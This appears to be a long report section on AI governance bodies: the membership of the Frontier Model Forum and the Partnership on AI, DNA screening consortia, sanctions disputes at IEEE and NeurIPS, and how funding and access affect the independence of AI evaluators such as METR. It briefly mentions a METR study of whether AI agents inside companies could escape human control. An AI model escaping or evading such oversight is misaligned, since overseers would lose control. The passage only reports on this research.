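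Companies sometimes lose outright. In 2016 representatives of American banks asked the group writing a new version of web encryption to keep an older method that let banks inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The group refused because the older method let anyone who obtained a server's key read messages they had recorded earlier. Later proposals for an optional inspection feature also failed to win consensus. In 2018 ETSI, another standards body, based in Europe and made up of member organisations, published a variant that allowed the inspection these companies wanted.

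AI researchers could use the IETF's approach for questions they can discuss in public, such as how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape. It would work badly for getting promises from companies, because an OpenAI engineer could agree at a meeting that a safeguard was necessary but could not commit OpenAI to installing it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's admission rule

The Frontier Model Forum's members are companies, and it admits very few. Its *Membership* page sets three conditions. First, an applicant must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Second, it must have a safety record, which includes publicly acknowledging that such models pose risks to the public, publishing guidelines for dealing with those risks, supporting outside research and having safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. Third, it must take part in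 the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

At its launch in July 2023, the Forum defined frontier models as those that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, according to *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*. Taken literally, this would cover almost nothing except a new release that beat every existing model. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition broad enough to include companies slightly behind the leaders.

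If a company applies in December 2026, its model is compared with models that were already in wide use in December 2025. The model can be several months behind this autumn's best and still qualify. But the standard keeps rising, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon fall below it.

The best Chinese labs would probably meet the Forum's capability criterion. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was well ahead of the models that were widely used a year before its release. The criteria do not mention nationality, but Moonshot would have to convince the Forum of its safety record. Three members are also using the Forum to detect Chinese companies that copy their models, which makes an invitation unlikely.

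Releasing open models does not disqualify a company from the Frontier Model Forum either. Meta was already giving away its Llama models when it joined in May 2024. According to the Forum, Meta and Amazon had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. A developer of open models can meet the requirement for safety reviews by holding a model back before release.

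Most start-ups would lack the resources to qualify. A well-funded one might qualify before it had many customers, because the rule accepts the ability to develop frontier models as well as the ability to deploy them. Firms that only test models cannot join, even though they find some of the flaws that members need to know about. The safety condition also excludes any company that will not publicly admit that frontier models are dangerous. Members can therefore start work without arguing over whether the danger exists, but the group leaves out the companies that most need persuading.

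No company has joined the Frontier Model Forum since Amazon and Meta, judging by the announcements in its *Publications* up to September 2026. Each of the six member companies has one director, and nobody else has a seat on the board. In 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* promised a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society, but the current version no longer mentions it.

A small membership makes sense for sharing jailbreaks, since each extra recipient could leak them. It is harder to justify when the Forum writes guidance for the whole industry, because start-ups and outside researchers could point out where the advice suits only large companies. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same problem with rules that may later apply to developers outside its three founding companies.

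### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI tried to avoid this problem by giving outsiders half the seats on its board. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote for DeepMind that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability". Its co-chair, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, said the Partnership would be "fiercely independent", according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. The founding companies funded it but did not disclose how much they paid.

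THE Journal's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported that Apple took a board seat in January 2017 and that six directors from outside the founding companies joined at the same time. One of the six was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit and so counted in the non-profit half. A later roster in Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists nine directors from companies, now including OpenAI's, and nine from elsewhere. Equal numbers are therefore less secure than they look, because an organisation can move from one half to the other while its director keeps the same seat.

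The bylaws require the two halves to be equal, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Every new member needs the board's approval, and companies that join make a yearly contribution. Directors approve the overall strategy but have no say in a project's conclusions. Amazon's director therefore cannot remove a recommendation that would hurt Amazon's sales, though Amazon does not have to follow it.

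By 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. One was Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights worldwide and had joined about a year earlier. It wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", but it resigned in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had seen no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. Members also disagreed so much that their joint work was of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and it concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

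The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest overseen by the Partnership. Lyons also believed that the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled the issue internally, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, the Partnership had published educational material without taking a position, because it decided case by case where it could be most useful.

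Without the companies' names, outsiders could not check Lyons's claim about fairness. The membership probably explains the Partnership's silence on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban it. Neither half of the board could easily have endorsed the other's view. The Partnership did oppose algorithms that help decide who stays in jail before trial, but its founding companies were not known for selling those.

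In 2020, outside pressure did more than the Partnership to limit facial recognition. That June, during mass protests against racism and police violence, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling it to American police. Access Now's decision to leave and spend its time elsewhere was therefore reasonable. But a group that leaves loses its chance to question companies in private, and the remaining members can easily ignore one resignation. They might have found it harder to ignore several rights groups threatening to leave together.

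Some of the Partnership's later work came closer to what Access Now had wanted. In 2023 the Partnership published guidelines for synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has created or altered). Supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, agreed to publish accounts of how they applied the guidelines. The scheme is voluntary, but outsiders can at least compare a company's account with its products.

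The Partnership now also works on AI agents, labour and people's trust in one another. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it published three reports on agents in 2025 and set up a council of researchers to advise on the independence and rigour of its work. New steering committees cover Europe and companies that use AI. The Partnership says it had 140 partner organisations by December 2025, 25 of them headquartered in the EU or Britain.

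The Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, took over as its chair from Jerremy Holland of Apple in 2026. Its vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab.

The partner list for 2025 includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The ACLU is still a partner, while Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, no longer appear. These three may have left for different reasons than Access Now. The balance of seats understates the effect of losing several prominent critics, because a foundation or a university can fill a non-profit seat without pressing companies as hard as a campaign group would.

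### Companies that stay outside

A body can persuade all its members and still fail because other companies never join. Makers of synthetic DNA have had this problem for almost two decades. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and received it at a London flat. A short segment is harmless, but a customer who bought enough of them might be able to assemble a virus.

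In 2009 five companies with about 80% of the world's capacity for making synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members screen customers as well as orders. They must compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, according to Bionity's article of the same title.

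The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. A new member had to show that it could screen orders, but EBRC noted that the consortium did not require retesting. A company could therefore join with good software and later neglect it.

Measuring how well members screen is also difficult. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a consortium working group built a prototype test, for which four developers of screening tools examined sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. The paper identifies unclear definitions of risk as one obstacle. Without an agreed list of dangerous sequences, two companies can both follow the rules and still decide differently on the same order.

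As of February 2026, the consortium still represented a majority of world capacity and screening was still voluntary, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). Protection depends much more on the least careful supplier than on the average one, because someone who wants to build a virus will look for a supplier that does not screen. A majority would be a better result for many other safety problems, such as pollution, where total emissions would fall by 40% if the companies responsible for 80% of them cut theirs in half. Companies outside the consortium can also offer lower prices and faster delivery, because screening costs money and slows orders.

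Voluntary screening may stop a careless buyer or an amateur who doesn't know which companies check, but it has proved much weaker against deliberate evasion. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, including consortium members, and that 36 filled them. Recruiting the remaining companies would solve only part of the problem unless screening also improved.

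Large customers can pressure companies that a consortium cannot reach. In 2024 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. A supplier that refused would have lost many American laboratories as customers. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

AI safeguards have a similar weak point. If one lab's model refuses to help someone grow a virus, they can try another developer's model. The safeguards on the most capable models still matter, because a weaker model may give advice that does not work. But those safeguards matter less as developers with poorer ones catch up, and the Forum's members cannot prevent that by improving their own models' behaviour.

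### National borders

Some companies don't join because a government restricts what they may receive. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department placed Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List, which effectively barred American firms from selling them technology without permission. IEEE, an engineering society based in the United States, had to work out whether the rules applied to its journals.

IEEE decided that its meetings, standards work and published papers could remain open to Huawei's employees. It was concerned about peer review, because reviewers receive confidential manuscripts and sending one to a Huawei employee might break export law. The *IEEE President's Column* in IEEE Spectrum explains that IEEE asked volunteers to keep a small number of Huawei employees out of peer review while it sought advice from the government.

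The China Computer Federation responded by announcing it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. On 31 May the US government clarified the rules, and IEEE lifted the restriction. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reported that officials had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publication activities. IEEE's president apologised for any miscommunication but denied that IEEE had ever banned Huawei's staff entirely.

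American export rules largely exempt published information, so they pose less risk to a body that works in public. Huawei engineers could keep contributing to the IETF, whose drafts and mailing lists anyone can read. But the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, whose members exchange confidential warnings, suspended the company.

AI bodies differ in a similar way. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), whose standards are public, had 305 members by October, including China's Ant Group. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange secrets about their models' weaknesses, has no Chinese member.

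In March 2026 a dispute broke out over who could submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the most important AI research conferences, run by a foundation in San Diego. The conference's new handbook barred papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among the companies affected, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

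Chinese researchers had considerable leverage. By 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Two days after the handbook appeared, the China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or providing it with academic services, as Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported. Some researchers outside China joined the boycott, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

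On 27 March the organisers apologised and replaced the link with one to a narrower list. NeurIPS (2026) blamed miscommunication with its lawyers and said that the corrected policy matched those of ACM and IEEE. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) treats the episode as evidence of China's leverage. The threatened boycott probably made the correction faster, but NeurIPS could easily drop the broader ban because the law had never required it. A boycott would not free an American organisation from a restriction imposed by law.

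The reversal did not repair the damage in China. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding trips to the 2026 conference. According to its *Statement* (2026), it also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects, though it would still recognise the papers' influence if Chinese scientific societies evaluated them fairly. This was narrower than a general refusal to recognise NeurIPS papers, but one Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

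Bodies concerned with AI safety have also had trouble keeping Chinese members. Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 as its first Chinese company and let its membership lapse in 2020, citing financial pressure. The Partnership has since admitted Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, but it still has no major Chinese developer. The Trump administration's blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was likely to make cooperation on AI risks harder, according to The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025).

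Some researchers suggested moving the NeurIPS Foundation out of the United States. NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 conference for Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. The meetings abroad may help people who cannot get American visas, but the foundation must still obey American law wherever it meets. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for computer chips, went further and reincorporated in Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared American trade restrictions. Its American members remained subject to those restrictions, and in 2023 some in Congress called for new limits on their work with Chinese companies.

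## Who pays, and how independence is lost or protected

A foundation can move abroad to avoid one government's rules, but it still needs money for staff and conferences, and its funders can withdraw that money. They may never have to make the threat explicit, because a director who knows that one company covers a quarter of the budget can guess which parts of a report that company will dislike.

Organisations that test or criticise AI companies usually call themselves independent. The word covers several things, most of which outsiders can check in tax returns, bylaws, contracts and staff biographies.

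### The parts of independence

American non-profits must publish a yearly tax return that shows how much of their income comes from dues, gifts, conferences and investments. The public version leaves out donors' names, so readers depend on each body to disclose who gave what.

Bylaws show who appoints the directors and who can remove them. The power to appoint and remove directors can matter more than money, because a funder without it has to persuade the board. Companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum have both kinds of influence, since they pay its fees and fill its board.

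An inspector also needs evidence, and the inspected company holds most of it. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically get only the public interface that customers use, and companies rarely let them examine training data or model code. With so little access, even auditors who have no obligations to anyone may know little more than a paying customer.

Researchers' freedom to publish depends on their contract with the funder. In 1990 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, finished a study showing that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as Synthroid, the leading brand. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study under a contract that required its consent before publication, and the results did not appear until 1997.

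Staff members' past jobs, and the jobs they hope to get next, are the hardest part of independence to check. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American companies. Between 2015 and 2017 one of those firms, KPMG, obtained secret lists of the audits the inspectors planned to examine. Some came from former inspectors KPMG had hired, and others from an inspector hoping for a job there. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case over the lists and over cheating in staff exams.

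A body can be financially independent of AI companies but still rely on them for access. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier labs' employees. But the labs give it free use of their models and decide what else it may see.

### What each payer can threaten

ACM earns most of its income from publications and conferences and only a small part from dues, so no single member can put pressure on it by threatening to leave. A conference with many sponsors can also afford to lose one. In 2021 ACM's conference on fairness in computing suspended Google's sponsorship after the two leaders of the company's ethical AI team lost their jobs.

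ACM still has financial interests. In December 2019 it joined publishers in a letter opposing a reported White House plan to make publicly funded papers free to read on publication. Many members protested, since they wanted their papers read and the policy threatened ACM's income more than theirs. ACM has since made its digital library free to readers and charges universities according to how much their researchers publish.

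If company fees supplied all of the Frontier Model Forum's $3 million in operating revenue in 2025, its six members paid an average of $500,000 each. That is very little for a frontier lab, so a member's strongest threat is probably to withdraw its experts and stop sending warnings about its models, which the Forum would find much harder to replace than the money. The members' three-year commitment protects the Forum from a sudden departure but gives it no reason to criticise them.

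Some bodies sell influence openly. Platinum members of the AI Alliance get a seat on the policy committee and are billed as anchor sponsors, while silver members mostly get working groups, events and publicity. The Alliance lists no prices on its membership page, but it says there that opponents of open models are "well-organized and well-funded", and that dues will pay for a publicity campaign and for briefing Congress. This is normal for a trade association, and its policy papers are not neutral advice. The line between advocacy and neutral work is less clear at the charity alongside it, because the two organizations share fundraising targets, including more than $100 million for open data, models and agents.

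Charitable foundations rarely sell AI models, so they have less reason to want a flattering report. But they can decline to renew a grant, and a patron's opinions can embarrass recipients, as Cyrus Eaton's praise of the Soviet Union embarrassed Pugwash's scientists. Foundations also tend to support people who already share their concerns. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding of many AI evaluators to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long worried about AI catastrophes. One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight AI Standards and previously advised OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR.

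It is unclear which way such ties would bias a report. Donors who fear catastrophe may prefer alarming findings, but some have also invested in AI companies, which could give them a reason to prefer reassuring ones. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. METR lists both organisations among its supporters. A donor who expects to give away the profits may not care much about the share price, but a careful reader would still want to know that the donor holds shares.

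Governments can supply more money than most foundations, but they can also withdraw it for political reasons. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them for research on misinformation or diversity. METR has support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Support from two governments offers some protection, because they are unlikely to withdraw it at the same time.

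### An invented budget

Suppose a body spends $12 million a year and has $2 million in reserve. Three AI companies pay it $3 million each, and the other $3 million comes from grants and conferences. It publishes a report that criticises these companies, and some of them withdraw their funding.

| Companies that leave | Yearly shortfall | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3 million | 8 months |
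| Two | $6 million | 4 months |
| All three | $9 million | Under 3 months |

These figures assume that payments stop at once and spending does not change. The body could last longer by dismissing people, but its largest expense would probably be the experts who made the report possible. The bottom row is also more likely than it looks, because a report that condemns a practice all three companies share gives them all the same reason to leave.

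Dues would make the body's funding much safer. At $150 a year, 40,000 practitioners would pay $6 million, enough to replace the funding from two of the companies. If a tenth of those members resigned over a report, the body would lose $600,000 a year, which its reserve could cover for more than three years. Replacing the funding from all three companies would take dues of $225 from the same 40,000 people.

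Recruiting 40,000 members would be difficult. Judging by the signature counts for *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division together employ fewer people than that, including sales and office staff. So the body would have to attract practitioners from banks, hospitals and software firms, who might reasonably ask why their dues should pay for inspecting frontier labs. ACM has more than twice as many members, but it offers them journals, conferences and professional contacts.

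### Evidence that money shifts findings

Medicine has the best evidence on whether payers influence results, because most reports of clinical trials name their sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes how researchers have studied industry funding as if it were a drug, comparing the outcomes of trials with and without it. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, combined 75 such studies, covering more than 8,000 trials.

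Cochrane's review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 63 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Neither interval includes 1, so chance is a poor explanation for either result. The evidence on side effects was inconclusive, because only four papers addressed them and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

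The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can also influence a trial before it begins, by comparing its drug with a weak rival or choosing a dose that favors its own.

This evidence does not prove that funding caused the difference, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a product to succeed. Some fields also show no clear pattern. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not.

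In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs from different companies, and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of them. The same drug could beat a rival or lose to it depending on which company paid for the trial, and good judgement about which drugs to test cannot explain both results.

More recent figures suggest that results favour the sponsor less often when even part of a trial's funding comes from outside industry. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, since researchers often cite a trial because its treatment worked.

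An AI evaluator has even more freedom than a drug researcher. It chooses which dangers to test for and how long to spend trying to make a model misbehave. A short, half-hearted attempt can produce a reassuring result even if everything in the report is true.

A professional association can also sell its endorsement. In August 1997 the American Medical Association (AMA) agreed to put its seal on thermometers, blood pressure monitors and other home health products made by Sunbeam. Sunbeam would pay royalties for five years, and the AMA would not endorse competing products. The AMA did not plan to test the products. Doctors protested, the AMA withdrew within weeks, and Sunbeam sued. The AMA paid $9.9 million to settle in 1998, and several of its senior executives lost their jobs.

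The AMA had the broad base of individual members that the invented body lacks, and its executives still looked for corporate income. Members' dues did not prevent the endorsement deal, but members found out about it quickly, because endorsements are meant to be publicized, and they could quit. If a lab persuaded an evaluator to drop one test, it would be much harder for anyone to notice.

### METR and Anthropic

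In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Three weeks later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

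Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some of the missing material was hard even to describe.

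Anthropic's reason for the removal was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious concern if AI research is already moving too fast, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. Readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. The removal matters more because, as METR explained, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

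The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published the second finding.

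METR had accepted weaker terms earlier in the year, when it studied whether AI agents inside four companies could escape human control. Any of the four could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good relations with the companies affected the study's design and some smaller decisions. METR resisted relatively few of the companies' redactions, avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its main findings. METR took no money from any of the four, so the pressure came entirely from its need for access.

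That September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outside scientists to form their own views. Companies would then find it much harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. By that standard, the assessment of Anthropic was only a partial success, because outsiders could read METR's reasoning but not most of the evidence behind it.

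### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

METR is one of twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which has tried to write rules for evaluators' independence. In September more than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside a lab. Under its conditions, labs may not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies could remove information only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

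Anthropic's right to remove anything non-public from METR's report was wider than that. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially. A company as large as Accenture could easily meet that definition, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a business group to sell Claude to large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. That partnership seems unlikely to pass the letter's rule against other significant business.

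The AI Evaluator Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in it. The checklist has a question on whether anyone working on an evaluation is simultaneously employed by the company being evaluated or its direct competitors, but none on past or future jobs. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, and the correct answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the standard required.

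AEF-1 also forbids control by the company under evaluation. It does not expressly forbid control by that company's rivals, although an evaluator must disclose any shares a rival holds in it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival might welcome a harsh report, just as the inspected company would welcome a mild one.

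Older fields have simple rules for conflicts of interest. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, as Bak-Coleman points out. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may not vote on a recommendation about a product if they have ties to its maker or a competitor, though they may discuss it. The AI Evaluator Forum could easily adopt both rules, since neither would exclude anyone from the field. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", because gaps in a checklist leave room for influence but don't prove that anyone changed a finding.

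### Safeguards on the money

Several companies can pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on one of them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund for frontier labs, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding companies together and make the first payment.

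Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in their study. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because these changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much the fund would have achieved on its own.

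The Gujarat factories also lost the power to choose their auditors. If the Frontier Model Forum's board decided who received money from an AI assessment fund, the labs would pay jointly but would still choose their own critics. The fund needs managers whom the labs cannot replace.

Longer commitments are easier to arrange. If each company in the invented budget had to give two years' notice, the body would have two years and eight months to replace one that left. The protection is weakest near the end of a contract, when a director who wants a renewal has most reason to avoid offending the company. Contracts that end in different years reduce this problem, although one will always be coming up for renewal.

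A cap on each payer would also help. If no one could supply more than 10% of the hypothetical body's $12 million, losing one payer would cost it at most $1.2 million a year, and its reserve would cover that loss for at least 20 months. But the body would need at least ten payers, and the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. US tax law already pushes many charities to spread their funding. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity that lives on donations normally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public, and most of what a large donor gives does not count towards that third. Trade associations do not have to meet this test.

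A levy set by law is the strongest protection, because a company cannot cancel it. American accounting adopted this system after the scandal at Enron, an energy company. In 2001 the body that writes international accounting standards asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's auditor reported in an email that the company's chief accountant wanted to know whether such a gift would bring access to the process. Enron collapsed that December. The following year Congress required companies listed on American stock exchanges to fund the new inspectors of audit firms and the board that writes American accounting standards, with larger companies paying more.

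Bodies funded by levies still face political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the audit inspectors and give their work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the plan did not become law. The terms of a levy also matter. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and Congress renews the system every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry. In return for the fees, the agency accepts deadlines for reviewing drugs, which critics argue make it hurry. An AI levy should therefore not expire every few years or depend on how quickly the inspectors finish.

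### Safeguards on the board and the report

Outside board members make it harder for funders to suppress a report quietly. On FINRA's board, members from outside the industry outnumber industry members. Their effectiveness depends largely on who chooses them and whether they have the time and staff to question what managers tell them. Outsiders who feel ignored may resign, as Access Now did from the Partnership on AI.

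A board with full legal control can still be forced to back down by people who control something it needs, as OpenAI's board was by the company's staff in 2023. A body that inspects AI labs would be in a similar position if its board were independent but it relied on the labs for income.

A right to publish costs almost nothing, and an evaluator can demand it before starting work. It needs to cover evidence as well as conclusions, and to allow removals only for a short list of reasons. Companies and evaluators will still disagree about whether a particular graph is a trade secret. Neither can credibly settle this alone, but a referee acceptable to both could read the disputed passage and decide. The evaluator also needs money for lawyers, since even a weak lawsuit could use up a small non-profit's funds. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliatory litigation and for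 funding that will continue after an unwelcome report.

### What distance costs

Many people who work on evaluation doubt that complete separation from the companies would improve it. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a frontier lab would have to rely on published papers to learn how the newest models work, and those papers leave out a great deal. One METR researcher came from OpenAI and then worked on the report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman rightly lists this as a conflict of interest, but the researcher may also have known which questions OpenAI would prefer not to answer. Inside knowledge also makes nuclear power's peer inspectors useful.

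Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as their counterparts in larger and older industries are, and pairs this with a conflict-of-interest policy. When evaluators refuse company money, foundations are left to subsidise tests that some of the world's richest companies could afford, and fewer evaluators can exist. Company auditors and building inspectors often take fees from those they check, but an auditor who signs false accounts can lose a licence or be sued by investors, whereas nobody licenses AI evaluators. Until AI has similar safeguards, taking a fee from the lab being evaluated is riskier than taking one in accounting, which has had serious scandals even with those safeguards.

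The argument about access is stronger. A lab that distrusts an evaluator can give it a week with a finished model instead of months inside the company, and the report will be worse even if the evaluator is honest. METR's closeness to Anthropic let it see evidence that no outsider had seen before. Without that evidence, its conclusions about the pace of research would have been little more than guesses. An evaluator that has seen the evidence can write a more valuable report, even with redactions, than one that hasn't.

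Evaluators face that choice only because they need the lab's permission for access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. These experts would not depend on the lab's goodwill for access, but they would still need to know what to ask for, and many would have learned that by working at a lab.
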